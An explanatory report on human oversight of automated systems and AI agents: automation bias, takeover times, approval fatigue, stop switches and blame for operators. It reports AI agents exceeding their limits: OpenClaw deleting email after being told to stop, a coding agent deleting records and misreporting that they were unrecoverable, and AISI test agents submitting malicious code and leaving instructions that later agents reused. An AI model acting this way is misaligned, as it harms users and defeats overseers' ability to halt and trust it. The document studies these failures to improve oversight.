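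The pattern holds beyond navigation. Victor and colleagues cite Onnasch and others' meta-analysis of 18 experiments on process control, aviation and similar work. More automation improved people's routine performance but left them less aware of what was going on and worse at recovering when something failed.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). A company automates a job because the machine does it better than a person, and then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator takes over only when something has gone wrong and the work needs the most skill, but her skill has been fading because the machine does all the ordinary work. A safety driver may go months without making an emergency stop and, unlike an ordinary motorist, may not even use the brake every day.

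Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking the instruments, can also keep a person from noticing a failure. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was nearly always right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations, although their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

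### The Volvo experiment

The most striking evidence on people seeing a danger and doing nothing comes from a test track near Gothenburg. Victor and colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, recruited 106 of the company's employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. Each person sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered, kept its speed and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers told everyone to supervise the drive and said they could override the car at any time. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, which left the person behind about three seconds to brake or steer.

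The first 30 people got only brief instructions. For this group the car braked by itself, so the researchers could observe them without anyone hitting the obstacle. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One person's eyes stayed on the middle of the steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person steered before the automatic brakes came on.

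For the other 76, the car did nothing about the obstacle. Sixteen of them had read a short manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility for safety. The other 60 had taken half an hour of classroom training, with videos of situations where the driver has to step in, and half of this group also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers in both groups got warnings if they looked away too long or too often.

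The warnings kept people's eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Among the 60 drivers who had classroom training, holding the wheel made no clear difference: nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, as did seven of the 30 who didn't. Of these 16 people who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Others said they had expected the car to deal with it. One of the five people who crashed after reading only the manual reported doing nothing "because I trusted the car".

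Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos of these 76 drivers to time their reactions. The obstacle had come briefly into view on a crest about 11 seconds ahead, before the lead car hid it again. Drivers who reported high trust in the car and drivers who reported low trust first looked surprised at about the same moment, typically seven or eight seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. All 21 crashes happened among the 46 high-trust drivers, and a third of the drivers who crashed never put a hand on the wheel.

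The drivers rated their trust afterwards, so whether they crashed may have influenced their ratings, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association, not a proven cause. But the timings fit what the drivers said in interviews. Most easily saw the obstacle but waited for the car to respond, and by the time it was clear that it wouldn't, they had hardly any road left before the obstacle.

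An operator can look straight at a danger without understanding it, but people tend to assume otherwise when they assign blame. If a video shows a driver doing nothing, with her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel, she looks indifferent, but it is at least as likely that she was wrong about what the car was about to do.

The case against such a driver is still fairly good. She had been told in class that the car doesn't detect objects on the road, and 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, so it was humanly possible to avoid. Her best defense is that half an hour of smooth driving convinced her otherwise. In the group of 16, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six drivers let it. Even after that reminder, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag a quarter of an hour later. If a single fault doesn't correct people's trust for fifteen minutes, a day of training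 probably won't correct it months later.

### Seconds to the wheel, seconds to the scene

The Volvo gave no warning, but some automated cars are designed to signal the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviews 129 studies of how long people take to resume control after a request or a visible danger. The average across the studies' conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

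Part of this spread comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. People reacted in under a second when they had to brake for a bright red stop sign. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where participants presumably saw no reason to hurry. A long handover time therefore doesn't prove that a person couldn't have been faster. Other differences are harder to explain by choice. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, and people were a second faster the second time they had to take over.

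People also vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the car until it asked them to take over, with no emergency. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the researchers advised designers to plan for the whole range, not just the average. This range matters for blame as well, because if a company allows only the average time, many competent people will be late through no fault of their own.

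All these figures measure when a person touches the controls or switches the automation off, which she may do well before she knows what is happening around her. UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, timed both the takeover and the driver's checks of her surroundings in a simulator study of 60 people aged 20 to 76. In UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, 90 per cent of heavily distracted drivers had looked at the road again after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls after 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation after 7 to 8. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer as well. At 130 km/h, a car covers nearly 290 metres in 8 seconds and about 540 in 15, so these people would drive some 250 metres without having checked their speed or what was behind them.

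Other work gives similar figures for understanding. Lu (2019) showed 34 people short clips of traffic and found that their sense of how many cars were around them stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report published by the British government, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds. It divides awareness into first perceiving what is there, then understanding it, and finally projecting what will happen next, which a driver needs to do to choose between braking and changing lanes.

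A person can avoid a crash without full awareness, since braking hard is often good enough. So an operator may reach the switch before she is able to make a sensible decision, and it would be a mistake to treat the two moments as the same.

### A time budget

The simplest way to judge whether someone had a chance is to add up the seconds she needed and compare them with the seconds she had. Suppose a supervised car is travelling at 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres a second, and a stopped van comes into view 60 metres ahead. The car isn't going to brake. Some plausible figures for an attentive driver are:

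| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detect the van | 0.5 s |
| Diagnose: will the car deal with it? | 1.0 s |
| Decide to brake | 0.5 s |
| Act: get a foot onto the brake | 0.5 s |
| Total | 2.5 s |

At that speed the van is just over three seconds away, and the car needs about 24 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. It travels 49 metres in the 2.5 seconds before she brakes, which leaves her 11 metres, so she hits the van at about 50 km/h.

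If she were driving the car herself, she would know that nobody else was going to brake, and she would not need the second spent on diagnosis. She would react in 1.5 seconds, covering 29 metres, then brake for 24 and stop with 7 metres to spare. Her eyesight and reflexes are the same in both cases, so the difference is the second she spent finding out whether the machine was handling the hazard, which a supervisor can reasonably wonder and a driver never has to. Simulator results in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* are consistent with this: people supervising an automated car made their first move in response to a hazard later than people who were driving, and with less time left before a collision.

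Training can't remove all of this delay. A former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a person who is paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. Singer's half-second for overriding the C-RAM gun therefore leaves the operator no time to think. Ana had three seconds after subtracting the two the drone needed to come to a hover, so the 2.5 seconds in the table would have been just enough, unless she had spent the first second of the drift reading the map.

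A time budget can therefore be evidence for or against an operator. If the van had been visible for ten seconds, the operator would have had more than six seconds to spare, and she could not truthfully have said that it happened too fast for her to react.

### Approving what software does

People who supervise software agents often have no such deadline, because an agent that needs permission waits for it. Their problem is the number of requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. The programmer Simon Willison calls the problem "confirmation fatigue" and thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour.

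The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful. A user who approves 930 refuses the other 70, which might include all ten harmful actions or none. We can't tell a careful user from a careless one without knowing which actions they refused, and the approval rate doesn't include that information.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. New users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. The most common reason for interrupting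 is to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacks, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. A typical turn lasts 45 seconds, but the longest run past 45 minutes. Nobody knows how many bad actions occur in the turns that people don't interrupt.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a less healthy pattern, based on interviews with 14 specialists in AI security and related fields. One theme is that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. This looks much like the trust that built up in the Volvo, but it develops over months.

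In February 2026 two academics at the Wharton business school named the extreme form of this process "cognitive surrender", which The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes as giving up control of one's thinking and adopting the AI's judgment as one's own. A person with automation bias may skip a check that she knows how to do, while someone who has surrendered no longer has a view of her own to check the machine against. If she then approves a harmful action, it is misleading to say that she considered it and judged it safe, but she also can't claim that she had no chance to consider it.

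Hurried approval has been reported in war. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army disputed this account and said that its analysts must examine each target independently.

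If the officers' account is right, they hurried because the list was long, not because a rocket was on its way. At 20 seconds per name, one officer can get through 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. At 20 minutes per name, he can get through 24. Whoever decides how many targets the unit should approve in a day therefore largely decides how carefully the officers check each one. That doesn't excuse an officer who approves a killing he hasn't checked, because he could see that 20 seconds wasn't enough and, unlike the Volvo drivers, he had time to notice that the job was impossible as set.

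People in a hurry would be unreliable even without an autonomous system. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* recounts how American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

### What helps people catch failures

Human supervision can work. Most of the Volvo drivers steered round the obstacle, even after a tedious half hour and with no warning from the car.

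A good alert helps more than almost anything else. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, people took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request came as a sound or a vibration than when it appeared only on a display, though few studies made that comparison. In the van example, a delay of less than 1.4 seconds separates stopping from crashing. Pipkorn, Dozza and colleagues found that when the car warned people early enough on a test track, none of them crashed. With an early alert, the driver doesn't have to work out for herself that the car won't cope. But a machine can give this warning only for failures it detects, and the Volvo never registered the garbage bag as a problem.

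Attention monitoring has a more limited effect. It nearly eliminated long glances away from the road in the Volvo experiment. It will also stop operators from falling asleep or watching a film, but it can't detect whether they understand what they see.

Training seems to help most when it includes practice. The classroom course didn't prevent 16 people from crashing, but in the driving studies, having taken over once before made people react a second faster. Airlines have long known this. The Straits Times column points out that pilots learn how each mode of the automation works and how it can fail, and that airlines encourage them to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills. Pilots also usually have height to spare, so a problem at cruising altitude often leaves them minutes to work out what is wrong by looking again, asking a colleague or reading a checklist.

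Supervisors are generally most useful when a failure unfolds slowly. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, so a programmer who spots a mistake an hour later can often still undo it. Agents also stop to ask questions, and on difficult tasks Claude Code does so more often than people interrupt it. The person can take as long as she likes to answer. But extra time doesn't help someone who doesn't think it is her job to act. When the Volvo drifted out of its lane, the people who did nothing had between 8 and 18 seconds to act before it steered back.

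### From the simulator to the job

Nearly all of the 129 handover studies took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and only five used a real car. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) lists further reasons for caution. Participants knew that they were in an experiment. The figures are averages, so some individuals may have taken much longer, and the slowest reactions are the ones that end in collisions. The studies also measured how soon people took over, not how well they drove afterwards. Simulator studies may overstate how much driving suffers after a handover, since Pipkorn, Dozza and colleagues found smaller after-effects on a test track than they had reported.

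The Volvo experiment used a real car but an inflatable obstacle, on a track with no other traffic and with a safety driver in the back seat. A few of the people who crashed said that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and some might have braked for a child. So a court shouldn't treat the 28 per cent crash rate as an estimate of how often safety drivers would fail on a public road.

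The direction of the effects probably carries over to paid operators. Reliable machines make people less attentive and slower to step in, and researchers have found this with navigation aids, simulated cockpits and real cars. The exact reaction times are much less likely to carry over. Paid operators have more training than most of these volunteers and more reason to stay alert, but they also work whole shifts, week after week, whereas the volunteers became less attentive within half an hour.

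An employer can test whether its operators are able to react in time. It could stage a harmless fault without warning in the fifth hour of an ordinary shift, repeat this with enough operators, and count how many stop the machine in time. If nineteen out of twenty do, an operator who misses a similar fault the following week can fairly be asked to explain why. If only four do, the safety plan relies on something most of the operators can't do, and the employer will have little basis for blaming the next one who fails.

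## Does using the switch stop the system, and when is stopping the right choice?

Even when an operator notices a failure and presses the stop button in time, whether she prevents harm depends on what the system does next. When Ana stops her delivery drone, it breaks off the delivery and hovers, which is sensible above a garden. If it is at head height over a busy pavement with a nearly flat battery, stopping it only postpones the accident.

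*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Even if the sensing and deciding go well, the intervention can fail because it comes at the wrong time, acts in the wrong place or doesn't reach far enough. Harm may also follow when an alert operator switches the system off, either because the halted system has no safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm, or because other people depend on it to keep running.

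### Four messages to an email agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked a software agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting her email anyway. Willison, who reproduced her posts, reports that Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept deleting email until she ran to the computer and ended the process by hand.

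Yue said the arrangement had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. An agent like this can keep only a limited amount of text in its working memory. Her real inbox was too large to fit, so the software condensed the text in memory and lost her instruction to wait.

OpenClaw had a stop command. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that a plain "stop" would have triggered it, but none of her messages consisted of that word alone. Within days the developers added more phrases, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", according to the release notes for OpenClaw (2026). The phrase must still be the whole message, so a frightened person who types a longer sentence may only be sending the agent another ordinary message. A typed request also works only if the agent complies, which AI systems do not always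 do, while ending the process works whether or not the agent complies.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and plenty of strangers agreed. Part of this criticism is fair. She of all people could have found out how to halt the agent before giving it access to email she cared about, and she was in no rush then. But it isn't fair to criticize her for the three minutes in which she was trying to stop it. She noticed the problem, understood it and told the agent to stop in words that most people would use. She didn't design the stop command, and one that requires an exact phrase from somebody in a panic is a poor one.

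Sometimes the operator can't tell that the stop has failed. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent, working through a separate service, keeps changing the shipments. The operator sees the confirmation and reasonably turns to something else. It would be wrong to blame her for what the second agent does, unless somebody had told her that the confirmation covered only part of the system.

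Checking what an agent did is more reliable than asking it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted 1,206 of an investor's records and then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover them. The article, published in Eurasia Review, therefore recommends independent records from the systems that grant the agent permissions and carry out its actions.

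### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had much longer than three minutes to stop its system but still lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account.

Knight had been installing new software on the eight servers that send its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened, the old code began sending orders with no working way to tell when it had sent enough. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the eventual loss came to about $10 million per minute.

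Knight's staff had some warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and people generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders.

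People were watching and saw that something was wrong. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technology staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too.

Knight's technology staff would have done better to disconnect the router first and investigate afterwards, because they could tell that the orders had to stop without knowing the cause. This is easier to see now that the total loss is known, though. Disconnecting would have interrupted the firm's business, perhaps for a trivial fault, and the staff had no clear guidance on when to do it. The SEC cited this lack of guidance in its case against the firm. The botched repair was also an honest attempt to end the harm, so it would be strange to blame the people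 who made it more than those who looked on.

Stopping the router didn't make Knight safe, either. By then the firm had a net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. It lost the $460 million on these unwanted positions.

### Switching off part of an aeroplane

A plane in flight cannot pull over and stop as a car can. If the crew turns off a faulty system, they still have to fly the plane in whatever condition the system left it.

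The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor, which disabled both MCAS and the pilots' electric switches. The pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a separate wheel by hand.

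The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes three flights on which a sensor gave a false reading. On the first, a Lion Air crew noticed that the plane was moving its own stabiliser, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew finished the flight using the hand wheel. On the plane's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes. They didn't fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

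Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise such a movement, act at once and follow a procedure they had memorised. These assumptions followed FAA guidance. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor failure behind the movement. On the real flights, that failure also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed pilots would respond promptly. The NTSB found that on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

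The third flight, Ethiopian Airlines 302, crashed on 10 March 2019. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain corrected part of the movement. He fully countered the second push, but the plane still tended to dive. The crew then used the cutout switches. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where it was, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the cockpit recording suggests that about half a minute later both pilots were straining at the hand wheel and saying that it wasn't working. The flight data include two brief electric corrections shortly before the end, so the motor was probably on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

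#### What the investigators made of the crew

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) faulted Boeing for not giving crews procedures for MCAS. American and French investigators thought the report left out too much about the pilots. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. It held that enough electric correction would have kept the forces on the controls manageable even after the cutout (AINonline, 2022). French investigators criticized, among other things, the captain's failure to reduce thrust, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. The plane's excessive speed and the poor correction together made both the control column and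 the hand wheel too heavy to manage.

If the NTSB is right, the crew had the physical means to save the plane, but it is less clear that they had a fair opportunity to do so. They had to know to correct the stabiliser before cutting off its motor, and that the hand wheel gets harder to turn as the plane goes faster, and they had to act on this while dealing with several warnings at once. The NTSB points out that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months earlier, but Aviation Week notes that regulators required only written instructions, not formal training. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB itself wanted the airline's failure to prepare its crews added to the probable cause.

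The Ethiopian crew found the right switch and used it, so nobody can accuse them of doing nothing. Critics fault the order of their actions and how fast they were flying. The switch was useful only if the plane was still manageable when they reached for it, so the earlier Lion Air crew's survival with the same switch does not show that the Ethiopian crew should have survived too.

### Machines that other people need

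Some machines can stop safely but leave people without something they need. Switching off the C-RAM gun would prevent it from hitting a friendly aircraft but leave the base unprotected from the next rocket. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough to control advanced AI.

An operator's hesitation to stop a system is easier to excuse when people depend on it. Huang describes a coding tool at Amazon that deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An employee would know that halting a service of that kind on a suspicion could cause a similar outage. Her employer can make the decision easier by having a backup. The Eurasia Review piece recommends that military operators practise running essential functions without the AI, so that withdrawing its authority remains practical.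 An employer that has never arranged this bears some of the responsibility for her reluctance.

### A stop that worked

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began checking within minutes. They found that an AI agent in a hacking exercise had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

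The staff could do this because the agents ran on machines that AISI controlled, so they didn't have to persuade the agents to stop. Halting was about as safe as it can be, because the test machines were isolated and no member of the public was relying on the exercise. The staff stopped before they understood the whole problem. Reviewing all 122 runs took hours and days, and turned up 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

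The hour is less impressive as a measure of the whole response, because the behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports a similar delay that month. OpenAI's internal alert about its own agents came on 19 July, days after their attack on Hugging Face had peaked. In the AISI case, a human maintainer of the open-source project had refused the malicious code and investigators found no resulting harm, though AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases.

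Ending the runs also couldn't remove what the agents had left on the internet. One agent had posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI had to work with GitHub, the platform where this happened, to remove what was left.

Stopping also disrupted work, even in a research exercise. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The two-month delay was probably justified here, but an operator can't stop for every suspicious reading if each stop causes a delay like that.

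### When stopping is worth it

We can write the choice of whether to stop the system as a short calculation. Suppose the operator puts the probability that the system is failing at p. Stopping it causes a loss C, whether or not it is failing. An unstopped failure does harm H, and using the switch averts that harm with probability s.

If she lets the system run, the expected harm is pH. If she stops it, she pays C and still expects harm of p(1 − s)H, because the switch sometimes doesn't help. Stopping is better when

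C + p(1 − s)H < pH

which simplifies to

p > C/(sH).

If stopping the system costs $100, a failure would do $10,000 of harm and the switch always works, the operator should stop the system once the chance of a failure exceeds 1 per cent. If the switch works only half the time, pressing it prevents half as much harm on average, so they should wait until the chance exceeds 2 per cent.

Waiting for more evidence changes both p and s. Suppose that Ana, with five seconds left, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the drone is failing, and the button has a 90 per cent chance of working. Pressing it then has a 9 per cent chance of preventing an accident. Two seconds later she is 60 per cent sure that the drone is failing, but the button has only a 10 per cent chance of working in time, so the chance that pressing it prevents an accident has dropped to 6 per cent. She has less reason to press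 even though she is much more confident that something is wrong. The Volvo drivers who waited to see whether their car would deal with the obstacle were unknowingly giving up time to act in exchange for more certainty.

#### What a good alarm is worth

An alarm should raise p, but often by less than people expect. Suppose one drone flight in 10,000 goes wrong. The alarm catches 99 per cent of the failures and also goes off on 1 per cent of the flights that are fine. In 10,000 flights there will be:

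| | Flights | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1 | 0.99 |
| Normal flights | 9,999 | 99.99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100.98 |

Dividing 0.99 by 100.98 gives about 0.0098, so an alarm is right about 1 time in 102. Although the alarm is 99 per cent accurate, normal flights so outnumber failures that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

With p at 1 in 102, stopping is worthwhile only if H is more than about 102 times C, or about 204 times C if the switch works half the time. The alarm is still informative, since without it H would have to be 10,000 times C to justify stopping. Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching the 1 per cent of failures the alarm misses. If the alarm went off on only 0.1 per cent of normal flights, it would be right about 1 time in 11.

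The formula's obvious weakness is that it adds up costs and harms as if they all fell on one person, when the company bears the cost of a late parcel and the woman on the pavement gets the broken arm. She gains nothing from the delivery, and she could reasonably insist that Ana give the arm more weight than its price in medical bills and lost wages. The formula also leaves out alternatives to stopping, although an operator can sometimes slow the machine down or take away some of its permissions, which costs less. It is best used as a rough guide for identifying clear mistakes, and an operator deserves no blame for either choice when the formula's two sides are close.

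### If she ignored the alarm

If Ana ignores such an alarm and it turns out to be real, knowing that most of them are false isn't enough to judge whether ignoring it was reasonable.

Suppose a failed flight does $20,000 of harm on average, including the many that would hit nobody, and a stop costs $50 in delay. Stopping is worthwhile if the harm exceeds 102 × $50, or $5,100, so she should stop every time, even though she will be wrong 101 times out of 102. If the button were half as reliable, the threshold would rise to $10,200, and she should still stop. A person can be nearly certain that an alarm is false and still be at fault for ignoring it, as people accept when they leave the building for every fire alarm.

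Now suppose a stop costs $300 because a technician has to drive out and collect the drone. The threshold rises to $30,600, and Ana is right to let the drone carry on if the alarm is her only evidence. If it then hurts somebody, her decision was still reasonable. An investigator who knows how the flight ended will find this hard to believe, since the one alarm he is looking at was real.

Looking at the picture can change whether she should stop the drone. Suppose the picture looks wrong in nine out of ten real failures and in one out of ten false alarms. If it looks wrong, the chance of a real failure rises from 1 in 102 to about 1 in 12, and stopping is worthwhile once the harm exceeds about $3,700. If it looks normal, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 900. With $20,000 at stake, she should therefore stop the drone only if the picture looks wrong.

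Nobody can do this arithmetic in three seconds, and Ana may not know any of the numbers. Her company knows them or could find them out, so it can work out in advance whether staff should stop the system at every alarm or check first, and tell them. An operator who ignores a clear instruction to stop at every alarm is much easier to blame than one whose employer gave her an alarm without telling her how often it is wrong.

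### Blamed for stopping, blamed for not stopping

Operators can also do harm by stopping. A safety driver who brakes hard on a motorway because a shadow startled her may cause a pile-up. If she had little reason to think the car was failing and good reason to think somebody was close behind, she is at fault, even though she meant well. "When in doubt, stop" is good advice only where stopping causes little harm or disruption and the machine has a safe state.

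But many operators face blame whether or not they stop the system. Suppose Ana's company reprimands her for every needless stop and blames her for any accident she fails to prevent. If she stops at every alarm, she will get about 101 reprimands for each real failure she catches. If she cared only about her own record, she would stop only if being blamed for an accident were more than 101 times as bad as a reprimand. Her decision would then have little to do with how bad a late parcel or a broken arm is.

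A company can fairly criticise an operator for a needless stop if she had no good reason for it, and for a missed failure if she had good reason to stop. It can't fairly criticise her for both based on how things turned out, because she has to choose before she knows the outcome. If it did, no policy, however careful, would protect her from criticism.

Soldiers face a harsher version of this problem, since a wrong stop can also kill people. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp expect people to hesitate before overriding an autonomous weapon because they fear their own judgment is wrong. This hesitation will grow as the weapons become more accurate. Jensen and Sharp want armed forces to encourage overrides when circumstances call for them, and to have a way of penalising people for wrongful ones. They also say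 that a commander who cannot turn a weapon off cannot be responsible when it goes wrong.

A soldier who is encouraged to override a machine but can be penalized for doing so may decide that leaving it alone is safer for his career. Jensen and Sharp argue that nobody should bear responsibility for an override that was justifiable in the circumstances, whatever its results. This is the right standard, but to be fair it must also protect a soldier who justifiably let the machine continue, or the blame will only shift from overriding to not overriding.

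They use the example of a Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming missile strike, although his computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false. Acting on it might have been catastrophic, so by the same reasoning that Ana should stop a low-value flight at every alarm, he was right to distrust a very reliable one. Jensen and Sharp say that he could legally have reported the warning.

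Later evidence confirmed that no missiles had been coming, so people could recognise what he had done. Most operators don't get that confirmation. If Ana stops a drone that would have hit somebody, the result is a hovering drone and a late parcel, just as it would be after a false alarm. Unless the company examines the flight data, it will probably record her correct decision as a needless stop.

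## What has happened to operators who did not stop the machine?

The best-known operator who failed to stop a machine is Rafaela Vasquez, who was at the wheel of a self-driving Uber test car when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Her case resembles the story of Ana and the film, except that the victim died. The car recorded so much data that investigators could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second.

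### Tempe, second by second

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. Vasquez, who was 44, was alone in it. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which she could do by steering, braking or pushing down a red knob. At 9:58 pm the car was doing about 44 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road at a point without a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the last six seconds went like this:

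| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer round her |
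| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path. A collision is imminent, and the software holds off braking |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from where the object had been, but it discarded that history whenever the classification changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as a new object that wasn't moving. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

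Uber built in the delay at 1.2 seconds because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software waited one second before any emergency braking. Vasquez could take over during that second, but she got no alert when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision entirely. By then it couldn't, so the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph without braking hard. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

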